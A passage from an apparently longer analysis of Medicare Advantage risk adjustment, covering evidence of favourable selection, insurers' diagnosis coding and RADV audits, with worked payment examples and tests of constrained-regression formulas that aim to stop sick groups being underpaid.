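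Brown and colleagues tested the prediction with a national survey linked to Medicare records from 1994 to 2006. They compared people about to leave traditional Medicare for a private plan with people who stayed, using both groups' spending in the year before the move. Before 2004, the joiners had cost $2,847 less a year than the stayers, and this gap barely changed afterwards. The joiners' risk scores had been 0.305 lower but then rose by 0.106 relative to the stayers'. Insurers were now receiving people who had more diagnoses than before but cost no more. At a given score, joiners' costs fell by $1,218 relative to stayers'.

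More thorough recording of diagnoses by private insurers can't explain this result, because the scores came from claims filed while everyone was still in traditional Medicare. The estimate is imprecise, though, because the sample included only 464 people who joined after the change. With a standard error of $604, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about $2,400.

Brown and colleagues also looked for signs that enrollment in private plans followed errors in the payment formula. The formula put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer in one category, although breast cancer costs less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women in this category became more likely to join private plans and men did not. Across 20 combinations of disease and sex, people in the overpaid combinations joined more often after 2004, but not before. This suggests that insurers attracted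 overpaid patients, but it is weaker evidence that they deterred underpaid ones, and Brown and colleagues could not observe what the insurers had done. They suggest that insurers may have used targeted advertising, since insurers have the data to find groups such as Hispanic patients with heart failure, who cost about $3,500 less than insurers are paid for them.

McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse (2012), whom Brown and colleagues cite, found less selection in 2007 and 2008 than in 2004 to 2006. They argue that insurers had less reason to be selective because Medicare had by then raised its base payments to 113 or 114 percent of traditional Medicare's costs, which let insurers profit from almost anyone. But MedPAC, using records for all Medicare members, found selection in 2007 and 2008 at nearly the level Brown and colleagues had reported for the earlier years.

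Newhouse, Price and colleagues disagreed more directly in *How Much Favorable Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?* (2015). They concluded that reforms beginning in 2004 had markedly reduced overpayment from selection, and that some of what remained probably reflected lasting differences between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. For example, if people who use a lot of care dislike restricted networks, they will stay in traditional Medicare even if no insurer tries to keep them out.

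The Brown study's claim about total cost also weakened between versions. An earlier working paper put the excess payments at $30 billion in 2006 and reported that they had risen after risk adjustment. The published abstract says only that the researchers found no evidence of a net reduction.

### MedPAC's estimate of favourable selection

MedPAC calls selection favourable when people whose scores overpredict their spending join Medicare Advantage more often than people whose scores underpredict it. In the most recent large estimate, MedPAC projects that favourable selection will raise payments in 2026 by about 11 percent over what the same members would have cost in traditional Medicare. This accounts for $57 billion of an estimated $76 billion in extra spending.

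Medicare lacks a direct measure of what private plan members would cost in the government programme, so MedPAC starts with people who used to be in it. For each person's last year there, it calculates

*selection percentage = actual spending ÷ (county average spending × risk score)*

A person with a score of 1.2 who cost $9,000 in a county where the average was $10,000 would have a selection percentage of 75. Such unusually low spending tends to move back towards the average, so MedPAC estimates the change from similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare. It matches them on their starting percentage, how near they were to death and, for most, Medicaid status. By this method, Medicare Advantage members in 2023 would have cost 91 percent of what their scores predicted.

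The method's main weakness is that only 26 percent of members in 2023 had the records it needs. For the rest, including everyone who joined Medicare Advantage when they first became eligible for Medicare, MedPAC used the percentages it found for similar members who had joined in the same year. Outside research suggests that this doesn't inflate the result. One study of about 11,000 people found that those who chose Medicare Advantage at 65 had previously cost 13 percent less, after risk adjustment, than those who chose traditional Medicare. That gap is larger than the one MedPAC found among comparable switchers.

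Buck (2026), writing for the Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage, advises readers to take MedPAC's figures "with a grain of salt" because they are estimates. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy research centre, defends MedPAC and describes the industry's studies as part of a campaign to discredit it. For judging insurers' conduct, the size of the estimate matters less than what caused the selection. The figure is good evidence that payments are too high for the people who join, but it can't show how much of that insurers brought about. MedPAC counts selection from any source, including people's own reluctance to use care and illness that the score misses, and says that the available data often can't separate these from plan design.

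### Benefits designed around payment gaps

Better evidence of deliberate design comes from other insurance markets, where researchers have compared coverage of profitable and unprofitable conditions within the same plans. Carey (2017), in *Technological Change and Risk Adjustment*, studied Medicare's drug plans. After the government fixed its payment weights, new drugs and cheap generics changed the cost of treating some diseases, making some diagnoses profitable and others unprofitable. Insurers gave better coverage to drugs for the profitable diagnoses. Because the cost changes came from the drug market, it is harder to argue that insurers were just responding to members' preferences.

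*Screening in Contract Design* (Geruso, Layton and Prinz, 2019) found a similar pattern in the Marketplaces, where people under 65 buy individual coverage. Risk adjustment and reinsurance had removed the incentive to avoid most patients, but insurers could still identify an unprofitable minority by the drugs they took, and plans covered those drugs less generously. *Hospital Network Competition and Adverse Selection* (Shepard, 2022) found that in Massachusetts's subsidised insurance exchange, plans covering the most prestigious hospitals attracted patients loyal to those hospitals' expensive care, which gave insurers a strong incentive to drop the hospitals. *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression* reports that several Dutch insurers have said publicly that being underpaid for a group discourages them from improving its care.

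Medicare Advantage insurers therefore probably respond to similar incentives, but it is risky to infer intent from the features of a single plan. Dialysis, for example, is expensive, and patients with kidney failure know they will need it, so the theory predicts that insurers will ration it tightly if payments fall short. In 2022, about 90 percent of these patients in the main types of Medicare Advantage plan faced 20 percent coinsurance for dialysis, the most the rules allow. Traditional Medicare also charges 20 percent, so the coinsurance alone doesn't show that insurers are trying to deter these patients. MedPAC finds roughly no selection among them in either direction. Payments to insurers for these patients roughly matched their medical costs in 2018 and exceeded them by 12 percent in 2023.

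Narrow networks are just as hard to interpret, because they can help an insurer bargain for lower prices as well as deter sick people. *Cancer Center Network Breadth Not Linked to Lower MA Disenrollment Rates* (AJMC, 2026) describes a study of 24,444 Medicare Advantage members diagnosed with cancer in 2019. More than half were in plans that covered less than a quarter of the specialised cancer facilities in their area. If narrow networks drove cancer patients out, broader ones should have kept more of them, but the study found no consistent relationship overall. In plans that people bought themselves and paid a premium for, a 10 percentage point increase in network breadth was associated with a 4.5 percentage point decrease in switching. In plans without a premium, members were more likely to switch when the network was broader.

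### Members who leave after falling ill

Leaving a plan is common. From 2011 to 2020, 13.2 percent of members outside the special plans for people with Medicaid left within a year of enrolling, according to the Becker's article *Nearly half of Medicare Advantage beneficiaries disenroll from their plans*. Researchers therefore look at whether sick members leave at a higher rate than usual.

The largest recent study, led by Mark Meiselbach of Johns Hopkins University, compared 219,942 members who developed a serious condition in 2019 with 834,984 who developed none through 2021. Falling ill raised the rate of leaving by 3.3 percentage points, according to *Medicare Advantage enrollees more likely to leave after new complex diagnosis* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The increase was 1.4 points for people with one new condition and 12.8 points for the 1,010 people with four or more. *Medicare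 Advantage disenrollment jumps with each complex diagnosis* (Becker's) reports that 2.8 of the 3.3 points were moves to traditional Medicare and 0.5 were moves to another private plan. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2019, which makes it more credible that illness caused the difference.

More patients probably want to leave Medicare Advantage than do. Traditional Medicare has no cap on what patients pay, and many people buy private Medigap insurance to cover the charges. In most states, Medigap insurers can turn away someone who didn't buy a policy on first joining Medicare. Kwon, Jazowski and colleagues (2025), in *Medigap Protection and Plan Switching Among Medicare Advantage Enrollees With Cancer*, studied 180,057 members with newly diagnosed cancer. Those in states that guarantee access to Medigap moved to traditional Medicare at more than double the rate of those elsewhere,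 a difference of 2.5 percentage points.

These studies show that sick members leave, but they don't show whether insurers were underpaid for them. Medicare pays insurers more for many of the conditions involved, including heart failure, so an insurer may make money on some of the members who leave. Sick members may also leave because they want a wider choice of doctors.

Dementia allows a rough comparison of the two explanations because CMS added it to the payment formula only in 2020, according to *Risk Adjustment for Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias in Medicare Advantage*. *National trends in the prevalence of dementia in Medicare Advantage* reports that 6.3 percent of members with dementia moved to traditional Medicare between 2012 and 2013, compared with 2.6 percent of members with normal cognition, though its sample included only about 330 members with dementia. In traditional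 Medicare, 4.3 percent of both groups joined a private plan, so there was no sign that insurers had deterred people with dementia from enrolling.

In Meiselbach's study, a new Alzheimer's diagnosis in 2019 raised the rate of leaving by 8.6 percentage points, the largest effect of any condition. If underpayment were the main reason for the exits, they should have fallen once CMS began to pay for dementia. The two studies measure different things, so they can't show whether the payment change helped, but they suggest that members with dementia had reasons to leave that the new payment did not remove.

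Some people leave their plan too soon for treatment to have much to do with it. *Medicare Advantage Rapid Disenrollment Trends* (Balkan, Shroff and Meyers, 2025) counted people who chose a new plan in the autumn and left it the following January to March. Their share rose from 4 percent in 2017 to 12.2 percent in 2022, and to 20 percent among people who also had Medicaid. Bad choices or misleading sales talk could explain this as easily as insurers' efforts to shed costly members.

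### Insurers that withdraw plans

An insurer can also drop members by closing their plan. Meiselbach, Lavallee and colleagues found in *Forced Disenrollments Among Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Following 2026 Plan Exits* (2026) that closures affected an average of 1.0 percent of members a year from 2018 to 2024, then 6.9 percent in 2025 and 10.0 percent, or 2.9 million people, in 2026.

The closures do not fit a general effort to drop sick members, which should have most affected plans and places with sicker members. Special needs plans, which serve people who have particular illnesses, live in institutions or also have Medicaid, accounted for 5 percent of the members who lost their plan and 21 percent of those who could stay. The average risk score in traditional Medicare was also slightly lower in the counties where people lost plans, at 0.99 against 1.03, although a county's average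 is weak evidence about the members of one plan.

However, preferred provider organisations, which usually give members more freedom to see doctors outside the network, accounted for 49 percent of people who lost plans and 31 percent of those who didn't. Such plans may attract people who expect to use more care than their scores predict. KFF, a health policy research organisation, gives a simpler explanation in *Most Medicare Beneficiaries Affected by Plan Terminations in 2025*, which is that insurers cut plans and left some markets to stabilise their margins after they fell. KFF adds that some insurers are investing more in special needs plans, whose number has more than doubled since 2020. This suggests that insurers will seek out sick people when they expect the payment to cover the cost.

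### Whether patients get worse care

The evidence that patients are harmed is the weakest. Brown and colleagues found that members in poor health were less satisfied with private plans, relative to traditional Medicare, than healthy members were. Only people who described their health as excellent rated private plans higher than traditional Medicare. The sickest members were also the most likely to leave private plans. But this pattern existed before Medicare began to pay more for sick members in 2004, and it didn't improve afterward. It should have improved if underpayment had been the main cause and the new formula had corrected it.

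Researchers also looked for benefits from the new formula across Medicare as a whole and found little. People in poor health became less satisfied with their care relative to healthier people. In counties where private plans had more members, deaths among people aged 65 to 74 did not fall faster relative to deaths among people aged 55 to 64. These tests are too broad to detect harm to a small underpaid group, and satisfaction is an imperfect measure of care.

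Many direct comparisons of the two programmes are also limited because they look at members at a single point in time. *Health care access, affordability, and satisfaction following enrollment in Medicare Advantage* points out that people with greater medical needs are more likely to choose traditional Medicare. Private plans can then appear to produce better health merely because healthier people join them, which can hide any harm this selection causes.

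Patients who leave a plan may be better off, but taxpayers pay more when an insurer keeps the members who cost less to cover. The people most exposed to harm are those who become ill, dislike their plan's restrictions and stay because no Medigap insurer will accept them. In a study of who leaves, they count as members the plan has kept.

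## How insurers change the data behind the score

A predictive ratio takes each member's diagnoses as given. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer sends those diagnoses to CMS, which pays it more for each one that counts towards payment. Even an insurer with little control over who joins can therefore considerably change how ill its members appear in the data.

Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to record every diagnosis, since Medicare mostly pays them for the services they provide. The same person therefore tends to have more diagnoses on file, and a higher risk score, in a private plan. MedPAC calls this coding intensity. It lists more thorough record-keeping and fraud among the causes, and says they often can't be told apart with the available data.

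### Three routes into the record

Diagnoses usually enter the score through a medical visit. A doctor sees a patient about her heart failure and puts the diagnosis code on the record of the visit, which the insurer forwards to CMS. Each year's score uses only the previous year's diagnoses, so even a lifelong disease drops out unless someone records it again every year.

Insurers also offer members a health risk assessment, often at home, in which a nurse or doctor asks about their health, reviews their medicines and notes any conditions. An assessment can find an untreated illness, but it can also produce a diagnosis that leads to no treatment. *Questionable Use of Health Risk Assessments Continues To Drive Up Payments to Plans by Billions* (2024), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, traced an estimated $7.5 billion of payments in 2023 to diagnoses that appeared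 only in these assessments or in linked chart reviews, and in no other record of the members' care from the previous year. Either these members were going without care for serious illnesses or they didn't have the conditions.

In a chart review, coders working for the insurer read old medical charts and add diagnoses that the original visit records left out, without needing to contact the member. Traditional Medicare has no equivalent. According to Healthcare Dive, KFF found that chart reviews raised the payment for one in six members in 2022, and MedPAC estimated that they led to $24 billion in overpayments in 2023.

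### The same man with one more code

A hypothetical 72-year-old man lives in the community, has full Medicaid benefits and has one payment condition on record, diabetes with complications. Using the weights from CMS's worked example, his score is 0.626 for age and sex plus 0.186 for diabetes, or 0.812. A coder then finds a mention of heart failure in an old chart. This adds 0.406 for heart failure and 0.183 for having both diseases, raising his score to 1.401.

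With the 2027 normalisation factor, the 5.9 percent cut and a base rate of $1,000 a month, the payment changes as follows:

*before: 0.812 ÷ 1.079 × 0.941 × $1,000 = $708 a month*

*after: 1.401 ÷ 1.079 × 0.941 × $1,000 = $1,222 a month*

The man sees the same doctors and takes the same tablets as before, but the insurer gains about $6,160 a year. It gains the same amount whether his doctor was treating heart failure and forgot to code it, or the coder misread the chart. The extra money matches a cost the insurer can expect to bear only in the first case.

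### Separating coding from health

Higher scores in private plans could also mean that the members are sicker. Comparing average scores in private plans and traditional Medicare can't show whether this is true, because people choose which programme to join. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) instead measured the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, across both programmes. If healthy people move from one programme to the other, each programme's average changes but the county's doesn't. The county's average should rise with private enrolment only if the same people get higher scores in private plans.

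Suppose that private plans raise risk scores by 10 percent and that a county's average score would be 1.00 if everyone were in traditional Medicare. With 20 percent of people in private plans, the average is 1.02. With 40 percent, it is 1.04, regardless of who switched. Dividing the 0.02 rise in the average by the 0.20 increase in the share enrolled in private plans gives the original 10 percent.

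The method would fail if people in a county happened to become sicker just as private enrolment grew. Researchers can check for this by looking at timing, because a coding effect should appear a year after people switch to private plans, when their new diagnoses first enter the score. Geruso and Layton found this delay and estimated that private plans raised scores by 6 to 16 percent, with more intense coding where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated.

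MedPAC uses a simpler method, which Johnson describes in *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*. It compares scores in the two programmes after adjusting for age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution, and attributes the whole remaining difference to coding. As Johnson acknowledges, this assumes that private plan members are no sicker than demographically similar people in traditional Medicare. If they are sicker, the estimate is too high. Older evidence suggests they were healthier. Brown and colleagues found that people who switched to private plans, both before and after 2004, had lower scores before switching than people who stayed in traditional Medicare. But private plans now cover more than half of eligible people, and that pattern may not have lasted.

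By this method, MedPAC estimates that scores in 2024 were about 14 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and projects about 10 percent for 2026. The statutory cut of 5.9 percent brings the excess for 2026 down to about 4 percent, which is worth $22 billion. MedPAC's estimate of total overpayment then adds up like this:

| Source of the difference in 2026 | Billions |
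|---|---:|
| Favourable selection | +$57 |
| Coding intensity, after the 5.9 percent cut | +$22 |
| Everything else | −$3 |
| **Medicare Advantage compared with traditional Medicare** | **+$76** |

The last component means that, without selection and coding, Medicare Advantage would have cost slightly less than traditional Medicare.

Insurers dispute these figures, and part of the government now does too. Buck's memo for the Better Medicare Alliance cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at 1.5 to 2 percent. That is at most half of MedPAC's smaller figure, the 4 percent that remains after the cut. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*, reports that MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended its work to the insurers' lobby in September. The size of the excess is still disputed, but for auditing a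 score that matters less than the fact that both sides find an excess.

### Whether fuller records are more accurate

Insurers can reply that their records are better. MedPAC accepts that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out real diagnoses, and a plan that finds such diagnoses has a more accurate record of its members' health.

Some of the extra coding must be of this kind, but there are reasons to doubt that most of it is. If insurers were all just completing the record, their coding should converge, and it varies widely. MedPAC finds that 16 percent of members in 2024 were in plans whose coding intensity was below CMS's adjustment, while eight organisations averaged more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare. Federal auditors also find plenty of diagnoses that the charts don't support. In September 2026 the inspector general released audits of two plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare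 of Wisconsin, with almost $180 million in overpayments over two years, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans* (2026), from a trade association for nursing homes, cites federal estimates of roughly $17 billion a year in overpayments for unsupported diagnoses. (That sum can't be subtracted from MedPAC's $22 billion to find the cost of honest coding, because MedPAC's figure is what remains after the 5.9 percent cut.)

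Even a perfectly honest insurer with perfect records would be overpaid, however, because CMS sets the weights using traditional Medicare's incomplete ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have a disease and cost $17,000 each, while the other 800 cost $8,000 each. Doctors in traditional Medicare record the disease for only 100 of the 200. The formula then predicts $17,000 for people with the code. For the 900 without it, 100 of whom are ill, it predicts the average:

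*(100 × $17,000 + 800 × $8,000) ÷ 900 = $9,000*

An insurer that enrols an identical group of 1,000 people and records all 200 cases receives 200 × $17,000 + 800 × $9,000, or $10.6 million. Its members cost $9.8 million. Medicare overpays the insurer by 8 percent even though every diagnosis is true, because the $9,000 for people without the code includes money for the cases that traditional Medicare missed. If those missed cases are milder than the recorded ones, as seems likely, the overpayment is larger.

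### Cutting every score, and dropping diagnoses

CMS cuts every score by 5.9 percent, the legal minimum, and has never made a larger cut. A uniform cut is easy to administer and doesn't require CMS to judge whether any insurer was honest. But it penalises insurers that code lightly and leaves heavy coders with an advantage. Eight of the ten largest organisations had coding intensity at least 5 percentage points above the cut. MedPAC says the extra money lets such plans offer more benefits and attract members from their rivals.

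In its 2024 model, CMS removed some conditions from the formula and limited the weights on others. Johnson scored the same 2024 members under both formulas and found that their scores exceeded those of similar people in traditional Medicare by 18 percent under the old formula and 9 percent under the new one. The excess fell most for the heaviest coders. It fell by 23.3 percentage points among organisations that had been more than 25 percent above traditional Medicare under the old formula, compared with 5.0 points among those that had been 5 to 10 percent above.

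The new formula had a weight of only one third in 2024, but Johnson estimates that payments that year would have been $10 billion higher under the old formula alone. MedPAC's estimate of total overpayment fell from 20 percent in 2025 to 14 percent in 2026, which it attributes to the completed phase-in of the new formula and slower growth in scores.

A few codes account for much of the gap in recording. Among the ten conditions that contributed most to the difference under the old formula, 14 codes that CMS excluded accounted for 23 percent of the gap. They mainly covered vascular disease, mental health, blood disorders and immune disorders. Another 29 codes that remain account for 52 percent, mostly for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and severe obesity. CMS can hardly drop those, because they cover much of what makes patients expensive. Johnson also warns that insurers may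 adapt their coding to the new formula.

Removing a diagnosis from the model makes the inputs harder to manipulate, but it may also give insurers a reason to avoid patients with that condition, which the coding figures don't measure. Once a condition loses its own weight, least squares no longer guarantees that average predicted and actual spending match for those patients. If they cost more than the rest of their record predicts, insurers are underpaid for them.

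For 2027, CMS has restricted the sources of diagnoses rather than the diagnoses themselves. It proposed in its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Advance Notice* (2026) to stop counting diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which insurers submit without tying them to a particular visit. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, raises the objection that such reviews may be the only source of some serious diagnoses. CMS adopted the exclusion with an exception for members who switch insurers, presumably because a new insurer has no records of their earlier visits to link to. Insurers can still add diagnoses from old charts if they can link them to a visit, and a home assessment counts as a visit.

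### Checking diagnoses against medical records

CMS tests the inputs directly with Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits. It picks a sample of an insurer's members and asks for the medical records behind their diagnoses. Coders check whether the records support each diagnosis, and CMS takes back the payment for any diagnosis they don't support.

How much CMS can recover from an audit depends on whether it may extrapolate from the sample. Suppose an audit of 200 members finds an average overpayment of $1,000. The insurer owes $200,000 if CMS can reclaim only the overpayments it found, but $50 million if CMS can apply the average to all 50,000 members the sample represents. Only the larger sum would make a large insurer seriously reconsider how it codes diagnoses.

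A rule that CMS issued in 2023 allowed extrapolation for payments from 2018 onwards, as AHA's *CMS finalizes rule on Medicare Advantage risk adjustment data validation* (2023) reports. It also removed the "fee-for-service adjuster", an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare's own records. The insurers' case for the adjuster is stronger than it may sound. Suppose that traditional Medicare's data include 100 people with a code for some disease, that 90 of them have it and cost $2,000 more than other people, and that the other 10 are mistakes. The formula will set the weight at the average, $1,800. If auditors strike out an insurer's 10 mistaken codes, it receives 90 × $1,800, or $162,000, for patients whose disease adds $180,000 to its costs. An insurer held to a higher standard of record-keeping than the data behind the weights can end up underpaid for people who really are ill. (Missing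 codes in traditional Medicare push in the opposite direction, as in the earlier example, so the net effect is an empirical matter.)

Humana sued over the rule, and a federal court in northern Texas struck it down on September 25, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes*. The decision depended on whether CMS had given the public proper notice of its reasoning, so it didn't settle whether the adjuster is justified. CMS has appealed. AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, has filed a brief arguing that a final rule must be a logical outgrowth of the proposal the public commented on.

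CMS has kept auditing in the meantime. For 2020 payments, it uses two predictive models to rank members by how far their scores are likely to fall in an audit. It then samples 35, 50, 100 or 200 people per contract from the top quarter of the ranking, according to Mondaq's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions*. Targeting finds more errors per chart, but the results describe only those high-risk members, so CMS couldn't fairly apply them to everyone in the contract. EY (2026) reports that CMS also plans to buy an AI tool to help its human coders. CMS has a long backlog, and in January 2026 it had yet to recover money from its audits of payments made in 2011 to 2013.

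On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed further changes to the audits, estimating that the changes could recover an average of about $9 billion in overpayments for each payment year (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). They are part of a wider proposed anti-fraud rule that would also require Medicare Advantage insurers to report doctors and other providers they suspect of fraud (Vaidya, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, 2026). CMS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. The full $9 billion would be about half of the $17 billion a year attributed to unsupported diagnoses, and the audits would still not recover overpayments that come from recording true diagnoses more fully.

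### True inputs and accurate scores

RADV auditors check whether a diagnosis is true, which takes medical records and people who can read them, one patient at a time. An analyst who calculates predictive ratios checks whether the formula pays the right amount for a group, given the diagnoses on file. This analyst needs spending data on large groups and may never open a medical record.

A scoring system can pass one test and fail the other. The insurer that recorded all 200 cases of the disease would lose no money in a RADV audit, even though the payments it received would exceed its costs by 8 percent. RADV auditors also can't do much for patients whose illness nobody recorded, because they start from the codes the insurer submitted.

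The opposite failure is harder to see, and it is a particular risk when machine-learned scores are trained on data from the organisations they are used to pay or rank. Suppose 100 people have a disease that adds $8,000 to each person's costs, and an insurer has wrongly given the same code to 100 others who don't have it. A model trained on these records will add $4,000 to the predicted costs of everyone with the code. Its predictions for the 200 people will match their total costs exactly, so an auditor who groups people by recorded diagnosis will find a predictive ratio of 1, even though the model underpredicts by $4,000 for each person who has the disease. CMS limits this risk by fitting its weights to traditional Medicare's records, which private insurers don't control. A developer who trained an AI risk score on insurers' own data would lose that protection, and retraining the model each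 year would build each new round of false codes into its weights.

An auditor can catch this only by finding out independently who is ill, as with the miscoded arthritis diagnoses earlier. A sample of clinician-checked charts would be enough, so the two kinds of audit depend on each other.

### Overpaid in total, underpaid for the sick

An insurer that is overpaid overall can still lose money on some members, and the uniform cut can add to those losses. The table applies the actual 5.9 percent cut to the honest insurer with 1,000 members.

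| Per person | 200 with the disease | 800 without it | All 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual cost | $17,000 | $8,000 | $9,800 |
| Payment before the cut | $17,000 | $9,000 | $10,600 |
| Payment after the cut | $15,997 | $8,469 | $9,975 |
| Profit after the cut | −$1,003 | +$469 | +$175 |

Before the cut, the insurer broke even on members with the disease and made money on those without it. After the cut, it still makes $175 per member overall but loses about $1,000 on each member with the disease. A cut of about 7.5 percent would eliminate the overall overpayment but increase that loss to about $1,280. Cutting every score by the same percentage reduces payments most for the members with the highest scores, although in this example all of the excess payment was for members without the disease.

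Insurers earn most of the real surplus through favourable selection. An insurer could spend some of it on better care for the patients it loses money on, but the payment formula doesn't reward it for doing so. Congress could recover all $76 billion by lowering payments and still leave insurers with at least as strong an incentive to avoid those patients.

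## Experiments in rewriting the payment formula

Cutting every risk score by the same percentage can increase an insurer's losses on its sickest members. To remove those losses, CMS would have to change the formula's weights relative to one another. The usual method is to add a variable for the underpaid group, but CMS may lack the data, or insurers may find the new variable easy to inflate. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pay correctly for a group without adding a variable. They refit a formula to old claims and compare the group's gain with the loss in overall fit.

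### Making a formula match a group's costs

Zink and Rose used the records of 100,000 privately insured people aged 21 to 63. They predicted each person's 2016 spending from age, sex and 62 of Medicare's condition categories, as recorded in 2015. The underpaid group they studied was the 13.8 percent of the sample with mental health or substance use disorders. These people cost an average of $11,520 a year, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. Medicare's condition categories would have identified only 2.6 percent of the sample as having such a disorder, so the formula had no direct information about most of the group.

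Least squares, as before, sets the weights θ to minimise Σ (Y − θ₁X₁ − θ₂X₂ − …)², the sum of squared gaps between actual spending Y and the prediction. Average constrained regression minimises the same sum but considers only weights that satisfy a condition:

*group's average of (θ₁X₁ + θ₂X₂ + …) = group's average of Y*

The formula must predict the group's average spending correctly. Among the sets of weights that do, the regression uses the one with the smallest total squared error. The method comes from *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression*, a study of 16.5 million Dutch residents.

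Zink and Rose also proposed a softer version, which adds a penalty for underpaying the group:

*minimise Σ (Y − θ₁X₁ − θ₂X₂ − …)² + λ × (group's average Y − group's average prediction)*

The number λ sets how much weight the method gives the group's underpayment relative to ordinary prediction errors. When λ is zero, the method is least squares. A third method penalises the squared difference between the group's average residual and everyone else's.

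They tested each formula on people whose records they had not used to fit it. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Method | R-squared | Group's predictive ratio | Group's net compensation | Everyone else's net compensation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Least squares | 12.9% | 0.837 | −$1,872 | +$293 |
| Squared penalty | 12.8% | 0.895 | −$1,208 | +$188 |
| Net compensation penalty | 12.5% | 0.980 | −$232 | +$34 |
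| Average constrained regression | 12.4% | 0.996 | −$46 | +$4 |

The constraint removed 98 percent of the underpayment and lowered R-squared by half a percentage point. The last $46 of underpayment remains because the constraint holds exactly only for the people used to fit the formula. A regulator would find it hard to reject that tradeoff, but the loss of fit will be larger for some groups.

### What the correction costs, and who receives it

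Suppose that a group makes up a share *p* of members, that least squares underpays it by an average of *d*, and that the regulator holds total payments constant. Least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every variable in the formula. Any change in the predictions made through those variables therefore adds its own average square to the mean squared error. The smallest change that closes the group's gap lowers R-squared by

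*p ÷ (1 − p) × (d ÷ standard deviation)² ÷ r²*

where r² is the share of the variation in group membership that the formula's variables explain. Without the last term, this is the earlier formula for the gain in R-squared from correcting the group's payments directly. Dividing by r² gives the cost of working through proxies.

Suppose the formula underpays by $2,000 per member for a group that makes up 10 percent of members, and spending has a standard deviation of $20,000. If the formula's variables explain a quarter of the variation in group membership, constraining the formula to remove the underpayment lowers R-squared by about 0.4 percentage points. If they explain 1 percent, the constraint lowers it by 11 points, which would be most of the R-squared of Medicare's formula.

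The earlier arthritis example works the same way. A constraint on payments for people who really had arthritis would produce the $5,000 weight, because the formula can direct money to them only through the unreliable diagnosis code.

How a formula corrects a group's average payment affects which members insurers are paid more for. Zink and Rose's constrained formula raised the weight on schizophrenia by 180 percent, the largest relative increase. An insurer would receive nearly three times as much extra for a member with that diagnosis, and might receive nothing more for a member whose anxiety falls outside the payment categories. The group's average payment would be right, but the insurer could still want to avoid many people in the group. The insurer would also have a much stronger reason to record schizophrenia.

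Constraints have one advantage over new variables. If a formula paid extra for members with high spending last year, insurers could increase what they are paid by spending more. *Risk Adjustment in Health Insurance Markets* describes Dutch work that used past spending only to define the group in the constraint. Insurers receive the right total for people with high past spending, but the formula doesn't pay for the spending itself.

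### When the methods failed

The net compensation penalty can keep raising payments to the group even after the formula overpays it, because the penalty term then turns negative and further overpayment can still lower the total the computer minimises. Setting the slope of that total to zero shows that the group's average payment rises linearly with λ, while the loss of fit grows with the square of λ.

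Zink and Rose's results follow this pattern. R-squared fell by about 3 percent of its value at a λ of 10,000, 12 percent at 20,000 and 29 percent at 30,000, close to the 1 to 4 to 9 ratio that the algebra predicts. The two heavier penalties overpaid the group. Its average payment rose by $1,640 at 10,000, which implies overpayments of roughly $1,400 per person at 20,000 and $3,000 at 30,000. The squared penalty instead corrects too little. It weakens as the gap closes, and even at 30,000 it left two-thirds of the underpayment in place.

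Zink and Rose also tested the methods on an artificial population of 100,000, drawing 500 samples at each of two sizes. They fitted formulas that had the wrong mathematical form, some of which also lacked relevant variables. Average constrained regression, which had done best on the real claims, often did badly. The net compensation penalty was among the methods that improved payment for the group while reducing R-squared by no more than a tenth, but average constrained regression was not. Every real payment formula omits something relevant, so the half-point loss in R-squared in the insurance data is weak evidence of how much a constraint would reduce fit elsewhere.

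### Changing the spending data instead

Constraints of this kind assume that insurers should receive what a group currently costs. *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods* (Bergquist, Layton and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of how this can go wrong. Insurers lose money on cancer patients, so they restrict care until each patient uses only $1,000 of it. A regulator then fits a formula to this spending and pays insurers $1,000 for each cancer patient. The formula predicts spending perfectly, but insurers have as much reason as before to restrict care.

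Bergquist and colleagues write the loop as two equations:

*X = f(R)*

*R = g(X)*

X is the spending on each person and R is the payment for each person. The function *f* describes how insurers, doctors and patients respond to payments, and *g* is the regulator's formula. A pattern of poor care can satisfy both equations and so persist indefinitely. CMS weakens the feedback between payments and spending by fitting its weights to spending in traditional Medicare, but payments to private insurers still affect who stays in traditional Medicare, and spending there may have its own faults.

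Their solution is to change the data before fitting the formula, so that *g* receives the spending the regulator wants. They tried this on 1.5 million people in traditional Medicare by raising the recorded 2011 spending of everyone with a mental illness by 10 percent, a figure they call arbitrary. They then refitted the formula by least squares, holding total payments constant. For comparison, they added three mental illness categories from Medicare's drug formula and, in a separate test, constrained the original formula so that average payments for people with mental illness matched their average cost. The table shows net compensation measured against actual spending.

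| | Least squares | Spending data raised | Categories added | Constrained regression |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mental illness only | +$415 | +$748 | +$623 | +$1,058 |
| Mental illness with cancer, diabetes or heart disease | −$1,026 | −$257 | −$789 | −$434 |
| Heart disease only | −$101 | −$214 | −$170 | −$256 |
| None of the four conditions | +$273 | −$56 | +$217 | +$68 |
| R-squared | 11.38% | 11.32% | 11.39% | 11.35% |

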